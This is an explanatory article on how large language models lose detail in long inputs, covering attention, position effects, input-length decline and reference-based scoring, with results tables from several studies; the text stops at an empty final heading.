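# Why large language models lose detail in long input texts, and how this distorts the evaluation of their answers

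## How a model reads a long text and how its answer is scored

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which piece of text comes next. They can answer questions, translate and summarise, and people now give them long documents such as contracts, court files and medical records. The models use some parts of a long document more than others, and their summaries often leave out details that a human expert would include. This loss is hard to measure because many scores depend on the length of an answer as well as its content, so an answer can lose detail without losing points, or lose points only because of its length.

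### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. A common short word usually makes one token, and a rare surname may make three or four. The number of words per token depends on the tokenizer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation of a model released in September 2026, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words, compared with about 750,000 with the tokenizer of the company's older models. The same court file therefore takes about a third more tokens on the newer model, so a text's length in tokens is only a rough guide to its length in words.

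The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, defines it as all the text that the model can refer to while it generates a response, "including the response itself". The input and the answer therefore share the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up to 922,000 and the answer up to 128,000.

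Windows grew quickly to reach this size. Developers often trained earlier models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, according to Liu, Lin and colleagues in *Lost in the Middle*, and by 2023 some models accepted 100,000. The largest models now usually have windows of about a million tokens. Levytam (2026) gives that figure for Google's model in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*, and TechNode (2026) gives it for a leading Chinese model in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window*. A few models have larger windows. The company Subquadratic announced one of four million tokens in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Meta advertises ten million for its Llama 4 Scout, though independent tests suggest that Scout retrieves information less well past one million, according to aicentral in *The million token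 models*. The size of a window limits how much text a model accepts, but only experiments can show how well the model uses that text.

### Attention

Most language models share a design called the Transformer, and its central operation is attention. Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which at first encodes little more than the token itself. Attention mixes in information from the rest of the text. For each token, the model computes a score for that token and for every token before it. A high score means that the earlier token matters for the current one. The model then turns the scores into weights:

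weight of token *j* = e^(score of *j*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over the current token and all earlier ones)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The model uses them to take a weighted average of lists of numbers it has computed from those tokens, and adds the result to what it already holds for the current token.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the average comes from the first token. A real prompt might have a hundred thousand tokens. When a user asks what date the plaintiffs sued, a useful set of weights gives a large share to the sentence that states the date. If that sentence gets only a tiny share, the date contributes little to the average, even though the text states it in full. Because the weights add up to 1, a larger share for one passage leaves less for the others.

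A large model repeats this operation in dozens of layers, each of which runs many sets of weights in parallel. It uses the final list of numbers at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token of the answer thus depends on new averages over the whole prompt and the answer so far. The procedure does not require the model to go through the document and note what is important before it starts to write. Many recent models do write such notes, or "thinking", before the answer, but these notes are also tokens that take up room in the window.

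The same procedure explains why windows stayed small for so long. If every token needs a score for itself and each token before it, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 scores for each set of weights. A text of a million tokens is a thousand times longer but needs about 500 billion scores, a million times as many. Liu and colleagues attribute the small windows of early models to this quadratic growth, and the larger windows of later models to faster hardware and better algorithms. Subquadratic uses "sparse attention", a family of methods that compute only some of the scores.

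### Putting a document and a question into one prompt

The prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to a model. The model receives the instruction, the document and the question as one sequence of tokens, commonly in that order, with titles and line breaks marking where each part ends.

Liu and colleagues built such prompts in a way that many later experiments resemble. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google's search engine and paired each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, passages that do not answer the question, which the team chose with a search system so that they looked relevant. Commercial AI search products create a similar prompt when they paste in their search results. Experimenters can add distractors to lengthen the input, or reorder the passages to move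 the needed one, without changing the correct answer. A model that used its whole input equally well would score about the same wherever the needed passage stood. The models that the team tested did not, and the best-known form of the problem, weakness in the middle of the input, is called "lost in the middle" after the paper's title.

Legal work involves longer prompts. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) asked 12 models to summarise American civil rights lawsuits from the court documents. One case has 14 documents, together about as long as five novels. They sorted the 100 cases into five sizes, from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens, and the largest did not fit into every model's context window.

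The software around the model determines what happens to a text that does not fit in the window. Anthropic's interface returns an error if the input alone exceeds the window. Dou and colleagues instead cut tokens proportionally from the end of each document until the file fitted. For a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, this removes about three quarters of a 512,000-token file. Missing a fact because it was cut is a different failure from overlooking a fact the model received, but the two can't be told apart from a low score alone. The team attributes the steeper decline of the open-source models on its longest cases to this cutting.

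### Reference answers, precision, recall and F1

Scoring is simple when the answer is only a few words long. Liu and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers, which human annotators had taken from Wikipedia, however long the response was. One weakness of this method is that a model may know the answer from its training. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages in the prompt. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the document, unless the experimenter also knows how well the model does without it. Dou and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing mostly lawsuits filed in 2025, too recent to have appeared in the training data of most of the models.

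A summary has no single correct wording, so evaluators usually compare it with a reference answer, most often one written by a human. The references in the legal study come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website whose legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary. To compare the content of two texts, the evaluator breaks each one into facts, short statements that can be true or false on their own ("the plaintiffs sued in March"), and counts how many facts they share.

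Precision is the share of the answer's facts that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that also appear in the answer. Recall of facts is the same as coverage.

precision = facts in both ÷ facts in the answer

recall = facts in both ÷ facts in the reference

An answer can raise its recall by including everything, so evaluators often combine the two numbers into one, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

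F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reference has 4 facts and an answer has 6, and they share 3, then precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. An answer that copied an entire court file might reach a recall of 1 with a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51, while F1 is about 0.04.

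The formula has a second form, which follows from the first by substitution:

F1 = 2 × facts in both ÷ (facts in the answer + facts in the reference)

The size of the answer appears explicitly in the denominator here. F1 also weights precision and recall equally by convention, but a lawyer who must not miss a settlement may care far more about recall.

In the legal study, Dou and colleagues applied these measures to real summaries, scoring each one against a checklist of 26 items that experts had drawn up, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. The best of the 12 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, reached a precision of 66.6%, a recall of 55.3% and an F1 of 59.1%. (The F1 calculated from the average precision and recall is 60.4%. The published figure is probably lower because it averages the F1 of each case, and such an average can never exceed the F1 of the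 averages.) Precision above recall means that the summary left out more of the reference's content than it added of its own.

Precision is easy to confuse with faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the source supports. If an answer includes a true fact from the court file that the expert chose to leave out, its precision falls but its faithfulness does not. It is unclear how much weight the expert's choice deserves, since experts do not work from a fixed list. In the same study, 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, 6.8 on average. A score against a reference answer therefore measures agreement with one competent person's selection.

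### A Short answer and a Long answer

A small invented example will help compare scoring methods. A legal expert has written a 300-word reference summary of a long court file, containing 10 facts. Two systems summarise the same file. The Short answer has 150 words and 5 facts, 4 of which are in the reference. The Long answer has 600 words and 20 facts, 8 of which are in the reference.

| | Reference | Short answer | Long answer |
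|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 300 | 150 | 600 |
| Facts | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Facts also in the reference | – | 4 | 8 |
| Words in those shared facts | – | 120 | 240 |
| Facts not in the reference | – | 1 | 12 |
| Words in those other facts | – | 30 | 360 |

Every fact in both answers matches the court file. Each fact takes 30 words, and where an answer shares a fact with the reference, it uses the reference's wording. The example ignores function words such as "the" and "of", which any two English texts share, and treats a fact missing from the reference as having no words in common with it. Real summaries are less tidy, and this simplification matters for methods such as ROUGE, which count shared words instead of shared facts.

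Suppose that the file contains a settlement, and that the expert's summary mentions it. The model may fail to use the passage about the settlement because of where it appears or how much other text surrounds it. Or the model may use the passage but leave the settlement out of its answer to keep the summary brief. If the settlement is missing, the score may fall, or the answer's length and other contents may hide the gap from anyone who sees only the score.

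## How accuracy depends on where the needed passage stands

A position effect is a change in accuracy caused only by where the needed passage stands in the input. To measure it, an experimenter takes a set of questions and runs each one several times, moving the needed passage to a different place each time and leaving the wording alone. The position gap is the difference between the best result and the worst:

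position gap = highest accuracy at any place − lowest accuracy at any place

If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with the needed passage at the start, 74% with it in the middle and 78% with it at the end, the gap between its best and worst accuracy is 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues argued that a small gap is necessary for claiming that a model uses long inputs reliably. It isn't sufficient, though, because a model that answers only 40% correctly at every position has a gap of zero.

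### Shuffled documents and news stories

Comparing accuracy across positions works well when the documents are unrelated. If a prompt holds 20 encyclopedia passages and asks who designed a certain bridge, the order of the passages does not change the answer, so any change in accuracy beyond chance must come from position. However, search engines list their best results first, and a model may have learned from its training text to rely on the top of such lists. Liu and colleagues checked this by shuffling the passages that did not contain the answer and telling the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the needed passage was at the very start and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but it remained weak in the middle.

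The order of paragraphs in a news story affects its meaning. Suppose a story opens with a warehouse fire that killed two people, and its ninth paragraph mentions that "the owner" had skipped a safety inspection. If an experimenter moves that paragraph to the top, "the owner" no longer refers to anyone, and a sensible reader would take the inspection to be the main news. A model that now mentions the inspection more often in its summary may be right to do so. The difference between its summaries of the two versions would reflect both the paragraph's position and the change in meaning.

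Researchers can instead keep a document whole and ask about facts that already stand in different places. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, drew test items from the beginning, middle and end of United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one task, 12 models had to choose the sentence that fits a blank. They made the most errors when the blank came early in the report, and fewer towards the end. This is consistent with models making the best use of recent text, but the blanks differed from place to place, and an opening sentence may be harder to guess than a closing one. Most tests on natural documents have this weakness. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, audited 11 well-known benchmarks of long inputs and found none that controlled position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. The clearest evidence on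 position therefore comes from artificially assembled texts.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known of these piles is the one that Liu and colleagues built in 2023. They also ran each model with no passages at all, and with only the needed passage. These are the accuracies, in percent, for prompts with 20 passages:

| Model | No passages | Needed passage only | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap |
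|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was high when the needed passage came near the start or end of the 20 passages and low when it was in the middle. When the needed passage was 10th or 15th, the model did worse than it did with no passages at all, because the 19 passages without the answer lowered accuracy more than the needed one raised it.

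The other rows show that results from one model may not hold for others. LongChat's accuracy mostly falls as the needed passage moves away from the start, with hardly any recovery at the end. Claude-1.3 has a small gap, but even at its best position its accuracy is 16 points lower than with the needed passage alone. The other passages reduced its accuracy by about the same amount wherever the needed passage stood.

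A larger window did not improve accuracy. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5-Turbo with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the two versions' accuracies on 20 passages differed by at most 0.3 points wherever the needed passage stood. These 20-passage inputs were short by today's standards, averaging about 2,950 tokens for these models.

The U shape persisted through several changes to the test. GPT-4, which the team ran on 500 of the questions, was more accurate overall but still did best when the needed passage was near the start or end. Replacing the search results with random Wikipedia passages raised every model's accuracy, but the models still used some parts of the input less well than others. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the smallest (7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) did better only with text near the end, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters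 also did better with text at the start. People also remember the first and last items of a list best, but the resemblance may be superficial, since attention gives a model direct access to every earlier token. Part of the pattern seems to come from the models themselves, since Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found much the same weighting of positions in short texts after scrambling the words.

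Answering a question takes some understanding of language, so Liu and colleagues also built a task that needs almost none. The prompt contained 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, which were long strings of letters and digits. The model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle, and the lowest accuracy was 45.6%.

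Because attention reaches only earlier tokens, a model that gets the question last has already processed every passage without it. To test a possible remedy, the team put the question both before and after the data. On the lookup task, this brought every model close to 100%, even with 300 pairs. On the 20-passage questions, it made little difference. Accuracy rose slightly when the needed passage came first and fell slightly when it came later. Knowing in advance which string to look for makes an exact match easy, but in the question task the model must still tell the needed passage from distractors that resemble it.

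### The same test in 2026

With eight newer models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage design. They placed the needed passage 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th, and used 500 questions in each of four languages. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. Each ran without a separate reasoning stage. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

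| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, only the smallest model has a gap of more than 4 points between its best and worst passage positions. Larger models mostly have smaller gaps, though both DeepSeek models still have gaps of about 6 points in Arabic.

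Gaps of 2 points are hard to interpret, because chance alone makes the best of five results higher than the worst. Suppose that position had no effect, but that small accidents in the prompt switched one question in ten between right and wrong from one run to another. With 500 questions and five places, the expected gap would still be about 2.3 points. The English gap for GPT-5.2 is thus compatible with no position effect. Taken together, though, the models do show an effect, because most of their curves were still highest at the two ends, and chance would not put the low point in the middle for one model after another.

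Accuracy depended even less on the passage's position when the two DeepSeek models reasoned in writing before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of them and had not picked out the most relevant passage in 28%. The remaining 34% had no clear explanation.

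### The case that the problem is solved

These results make it tempting to treat the position effect as a defect of old models. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. On the 20-passage test, the gap fell from 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 2 for GPT-5.2.
2. The test was about as hard in 2026 as in 2023, so the models must have improved.
3. Reasoning before the answer removes most of the gap that is left.
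4. Real prompts are enough like the test for the result to carry over.

If all four hold, someone who uses a strong model no longer needs to care where a fact stands in a document.

The gap fell from 22 points to 2 when measured from the worst model of 2023, but Claude-1.3 already had a gap of only 4.2 points that year, with harder distractors.

The main problem with the claim that the test stayed equally hard is that the distractors changed. In 2023 the 19 other passages were those a search system ranked as most relevant, whereas Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset as the question. A question about a medieval king might then come with passages about football clubs and enzymes, which makes the only passage about a king easy to find. The random-passage test of 2023 suggests that this change alone would not have erased the U shape, but it does make the task easier.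 It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the models and how much to the easier passages.

#### Filler that resembles the question

In a study published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on grade-school mathematics problems, padding each prompt with other text to about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. They placed the problem either in the middle of the prompt or at the end, just before the model's answer. The padding was unrelated news and encyclopedia text, similar problems with worked solutions, or similar problems without answers.

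Unrelated text did little harm. Three of the five older models stayed within 4 points of their end-of-prompt accuracy at every length, although one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens. Unanswered problems did much more. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the four newer models in the shortest prompts with that filler:

| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | Problem in both places |
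|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 |

DeepSeek-V4 appears in both 2026 studies. Its gap was 2.7 points among random English passages, but its accuracy fell by 32 points in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the second test moved the question rather than a passage that answers it. Still, a small gap on the easy test clearly did not guarantee a small drop on the other. The result also counts against the premise about reasoning, because three of these four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had reasoning switched on.

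There are good reasons to be cautious about this study. Each accuracy figure comes from 50 problems, so one problem changes it by 2 points, and the smaller drops could shrink considerably in a larger test. The drops also did not grow steadily with length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens but 16 at 32,000 and 18 at 64,000. The prompt is also full of unanswered problems, which makes it somewhat unclear which one the model should solve. When the five older models answered incorrectly, their answer matched that of a filler problem 76% of the time if the target problem was in the middle, and 22% if it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions may describe the failure just as well as position does.

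The practical risk depends on the prompt. Someone who pastes in a contract and types a question underneath has put the question in the safest place. A request buried in the middle of a long email thread, among other people's requests, is closer to the conditions in which accuracy drops. Court files from a single lawsuit probably also resemble the similar filler more than the random passages, since the same names, dates and motions recur across the documents.

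#### Search results in real systems

Other evidence suggests that position matters less in practice than in controlled tests. Commercial products that paste search results into the prompt use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on such passages, then tried real search results.

They began by measuring how misleading each wrong passage was. They showed the model the question and that passage alone, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

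distracting effect = 1 − probability of declining

A passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor, and one below 0.2 as a weak one. With one relevant passage and four weak distractors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B followed a shallow U-shaped curve, from 80.8% with the relevant passage first to 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. The hard distractor misled the model more often at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle.

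This last finding explains what happened with real search results. The team took the top five passages for each question and arranged them in five ways: in the search engine's order, in reverse, at random, with the best-ranked passages where the model used relevant text best, and with the best-ranked passages where distractors did least harm. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.7% for Qwen and from 74.3% to 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. No other arrangement was significantly better or worse than the random one. With ten passages there was one exception, which the team regards as isolated.

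A good search engine ranks both relevant passages and convincing wrong ones highly. With the stronger search methods, more than 60% of the questions had at least one of these hard distractors in the top ten results. Moving the top results to the favoured positions in the input therefore moves both kinds of passage there, and the gain and loss roughly cancel.

The cancellation happens in the average over many questions, so the model can still miss the passage needed for a particular question if that passage is in a bad position. The study supports the narrow conclusion that rearranging search results is not worth much effort, but it does not show that models use every position equally well.

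The prompts were also short, with at most ten passages of about 256 tokens each, and the models could often answer without the passages. With no passages, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 92.2% of the questions in one of the three sets, so the position of the needed passage could make little difference. In another set, about obscure people and things, it answered only 49.6% correctly. The three smaller models could recall even fewer of those answers, and they showed stronger position effects on that set. The 2026 repeat of the 20-passage test could have the same problem, since a large model may have learned many of the answers in training.

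#### Inputs that nearly fill the window

Twenty passages totaling about 2,950 tokens take up 0.3% of a million-token window. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measured input length as a share of each model's window to find out what happens as the window fills up. Half the window is 4,000 tokens for a model with an 8,000-token window and 64,000 for one with a 128,000-token window.

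One study used six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and four sets of 100 small puzzles about invented people and objects, which the models could not have answered from memory. Each puzzle was placed at the start, middle or end of a longer text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. One question per puzzle asked about a fact stated directly in the text ("Is Julie younger than Julian?"), and another required the model to combine two statements.

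The position gap alone can't distinguish a U from a slope, so the team used separate measures for the two ends:

advantage of the start = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

advantage of the end = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

A model counts as lost in the middle only if it is more accurate when the needed passage comes first, and also when it comes last, than when it is in the middle. The strength of the effect is the sum of these two advantages, or zero if either is not positive. In the 2023 results, with the 10th of 20 passages as the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's advantages are 22.0 and 9.4 points, so the effect is 31.4. LongChat's are 13.3 and −0.3, so its effect is zero, even though its accuracy differed by 16.1 points between its best and worst positions.

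In the six models, the effect was strongest when the text filled no more than about half of the window. It peaked at around a quarter of the window for reasoning questions and at about 38% for questions whose answer was stated in the text. When the text filled more than half of the window, the advantage of having the passage at the start shrank sharply, while accuracy with it at the end changed little. For stated facts, accuracy became lower with the passage at the start than in the middle. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B answered reasoning questions best with the puzzle at the end, then in the middle, then at the start.

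Most of the loss in accuracy seems to happen when a model has to find the facts. When a model got the stated-fact question wrong, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly only 35% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. When it got the stated fact right, it answered the reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, and accuracy varied much less with the position of the needed passage.

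It is less certain that the share of the window filled by the text determines the shape of the accuracy curve. In the 2023 experiment, the same 20 passages filled about 72% of the window in one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 18% in the other, yet the two curves were almost identical, with a strong advantage for passages at the start. OpenAI may have been running one underlying model with two different limits, in which case the advertised window is a poor guide to what the model learned to handle in training. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the models saw mostly short texts in training, which would also make the length of those texts matter more than the advertised window.

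*HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, also found this weakness at the start of long inputs. It placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with text near the end, and on long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more reliably than one at the start. The usual advice to put important material first therefore suits short prompts better than long ones. If the pattern also holds for windows of a million tokens, which neither study tested, then in a court file of more than about 500,000 tokens, models would be more likely to miss details in the first documents than in the middle ones. The first document is often the complaint, which sets out who sued whom and why.

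## How accuracy falls as the text grows longer

The input-length effect, popularly called "context rot", is the fall in accuracy as the input grows while the needed passage stays the same. Suppose a lawyer pastes only the complaint from a court file into a prompt and asks when the plaintiffs sued. The lawyer then adds the other documents above the complaint, one at a time, until the prompt has grown from 5,000 tokens to 500,000. The complaint's wording never changes, and it stays directly before the question, where models usually read best. If the model gives the right date less often as the prompt grows, a position effect can't be the reason.

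Adding documents to a court file lengthens the text, but it also adds distractors, because every filing has its own dates, and for some questions it adds work. The model can find the filing date in a single sentence, however long the file is. To count the motions the judge denied, it must find every ruling, and a longer file has more rulings. A human clerk would also make more mistakes on that question as the file grew. Accuracy can therefore drop on long texts because of more text, more distractors or more work, and most experiments change more than one of these at a time.

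### Needles and haystacks

The best-known test of long inputs is the "needle in a haystack" test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. It is designed to vary only the amount of text. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long document, often a string of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and asks the model about that sentence. Strong models now get nearly perfect scores.

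A high score on a needle-in-a-haystack test proves little, although a low one would be a clear warning. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is about the best writing advice that the speaker got from a college classmate. The needle is a sentence about the best writing tip from "my college classmate", which was to write every week. A simple word search could find it. No other sentence in the essays could be mistaken for the answer, and the model can ignore the rest of the text once it has found the needle. Few questions about a real court file can be answered this way.

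In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues removed the words that the question and the needle share. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki to connect the two. According to Chroma, performance on such questions drops significantly as the text grows. Chroma objects that 72.4% of the pairs need outside knowledge, so the test measures both knowledge and retrieval. This affects how high the scores are more than how they fall, since the model needs the same knowledge at every length.

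Chroma stands to gain if customers distrust long prompts, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read. But it published its code, so others can check the results. Its own test covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions. For each of two questions, the team wrote eight needles. All were correct answers, but some were worded much more like the question than others. In short texts, the better models did well even with the needles least like the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell for all the needles, and it fell faster the less a needle resembled the question. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test.

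The team then added sentences that almost answered the question, such as the best tip from a college professor or the worst advice from the classmate. One such distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

All 18 models did better when Chroma's team shuffled the sentences of the haystack than when the essays kept their logical order. This is hard to explain, and Chroma offers no mechanism. If the finding holds up, tests with shuffled haystacks will overstate how well models do on real documents, which are coherent.

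Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. Users would notice this loss, but the test doesn't separate its causes, because the full history has more text and more distractors, and the model must also find the relevant parts.

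### Length without distraction

Chroma's filler was ordinary prose, which might itself distract a model a little. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the evidence, which is all the information needed, and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. In a separate run, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With the filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without it, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

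The filler was first essays, then blank space. One problem sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46, and asks for x3. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces in between, it copied the conditions correctly and derived that x2 is 100, but then concluded that it could not determine x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

In another version of the experiment, the team blocked attention to the filler, so the model could use only the evidence and the question. The prompt then differed from the short one only in the distance between the evidence and the question, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The drop was also similar when the evidence came immediately before the question, as in the lawyer's experiment with the complaint. Across five models and several kinds of task, the losses in accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

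There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the models recited the evidence in a separate run, so "perfect retrieval" during problem solving is only an inference. A model that can recite the evidence when told to may still overlook part of it while solving the problem. Second, the losses were mostly small in the larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and nothing on simple sums, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions but only 6.0 on the mathematics, which looks more like a specific failure on one kind of prompt than a general effect of length. The study shows that length alone can lower accuracy, but it doesn't establish a large effect in strong models.

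### Subtracting what a model can do with short texts

A score on long texts also depends on how good the model is at the task in the first place. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, measure that ability separately. They build texts of any chosen length by mixing the document that matters with others of the same type, and they drop questions that a model can answer with no document at all. A model's base ability is its average score at about 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The measure they propose, LongScore, is the relative change from there:

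LongScore at a given length = (score at that length − base ability) ÷ base ability

Four of the models came out as follows, with both of the right-hand columns averaged over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Base ability | Score on long texts | LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
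| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

Qwen2.5-14B has the highest raw score on long texts, but its score fell by 18.4 points from short to long texts, a loss of almost a third, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points. The raw ranking on long texts is the same as the ranking on short texts. Part of Qwen's loss may come from the setup, because both Qwen models were built for 32,000 tokens and the team extended them to 128,000.

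LongScore can make a weak model look strong. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, ranks second on it despite having the lowest raw score at both short and long lengths. LongScore measures how much of a failure is due to the length of the text, so someone choosing a model for a 100,000-token file needs the raw score at that length.

### Ten thousand documents

The steepest decline in the recent literature comes from a search task. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash a pile of short web passages and a question, and asked for the code number of the passage that answered it. The largest pile held 10,000 passages, about 950,000 tokens. The team ran 400 questions on each pile, and compared the model with a conventional search model. A search model of this kind turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and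 picks the closest match, so it never takes in the whole pile at once. The first two rows show how often each put the right passage first, in percent:

| Passages in the pile | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |
| Conventional search model | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Near-misses per question (expected) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 11.5 | 24 |

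Gemini's fall from 95.0% to 16.2% is not clear evidence of an input-length effect, because the search model fell almost as far, and it compares passages one by one, so the length of the pile cannot confuse it. The design of the test suggests why the search model fell. For each question, the team picked 24 near-misses, passages that resembled the right one, and the full pile consisted of the 400 right passages and these 9,600 near-misses. The smaller piles kept all 400 right passages and filled the remaining places with near-misses chosen at random. A pile of 500 therefore held 100 near-misses, and each question had on average 24 × 100 ÷ 9,600 = 0.25 of its own, compared with all 24 in the full pile. The third row of the table follows from this calculation.

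Much of the decline is therefore probably due to the near-misses rather than to length. How much is hard to say, because Gemini is more capable than a small search model and might be better at telling near-misses apart. A cleaner test would give Gemini only the right passage and its 24 near-misses, about 2,400 tokens in all. If Gemini still found the right passage in only about a sixth of cases, length would explain almost none of the decline.

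In one case from the same study, though, rival passages can't be the main explanation. The team trained its own small language model to search a pile of passages held in the prompt. On a set of Wikipedia-based questions, its accuracy fell from 97.0% with 500 passages to 0.5% with 10,000, while a search model built from the same base still scored 79.5%. The team had trained its model on piles of only 256 passages, so the result describes a model working far beyond the lengths it was trained on.

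### The same length, a harder task

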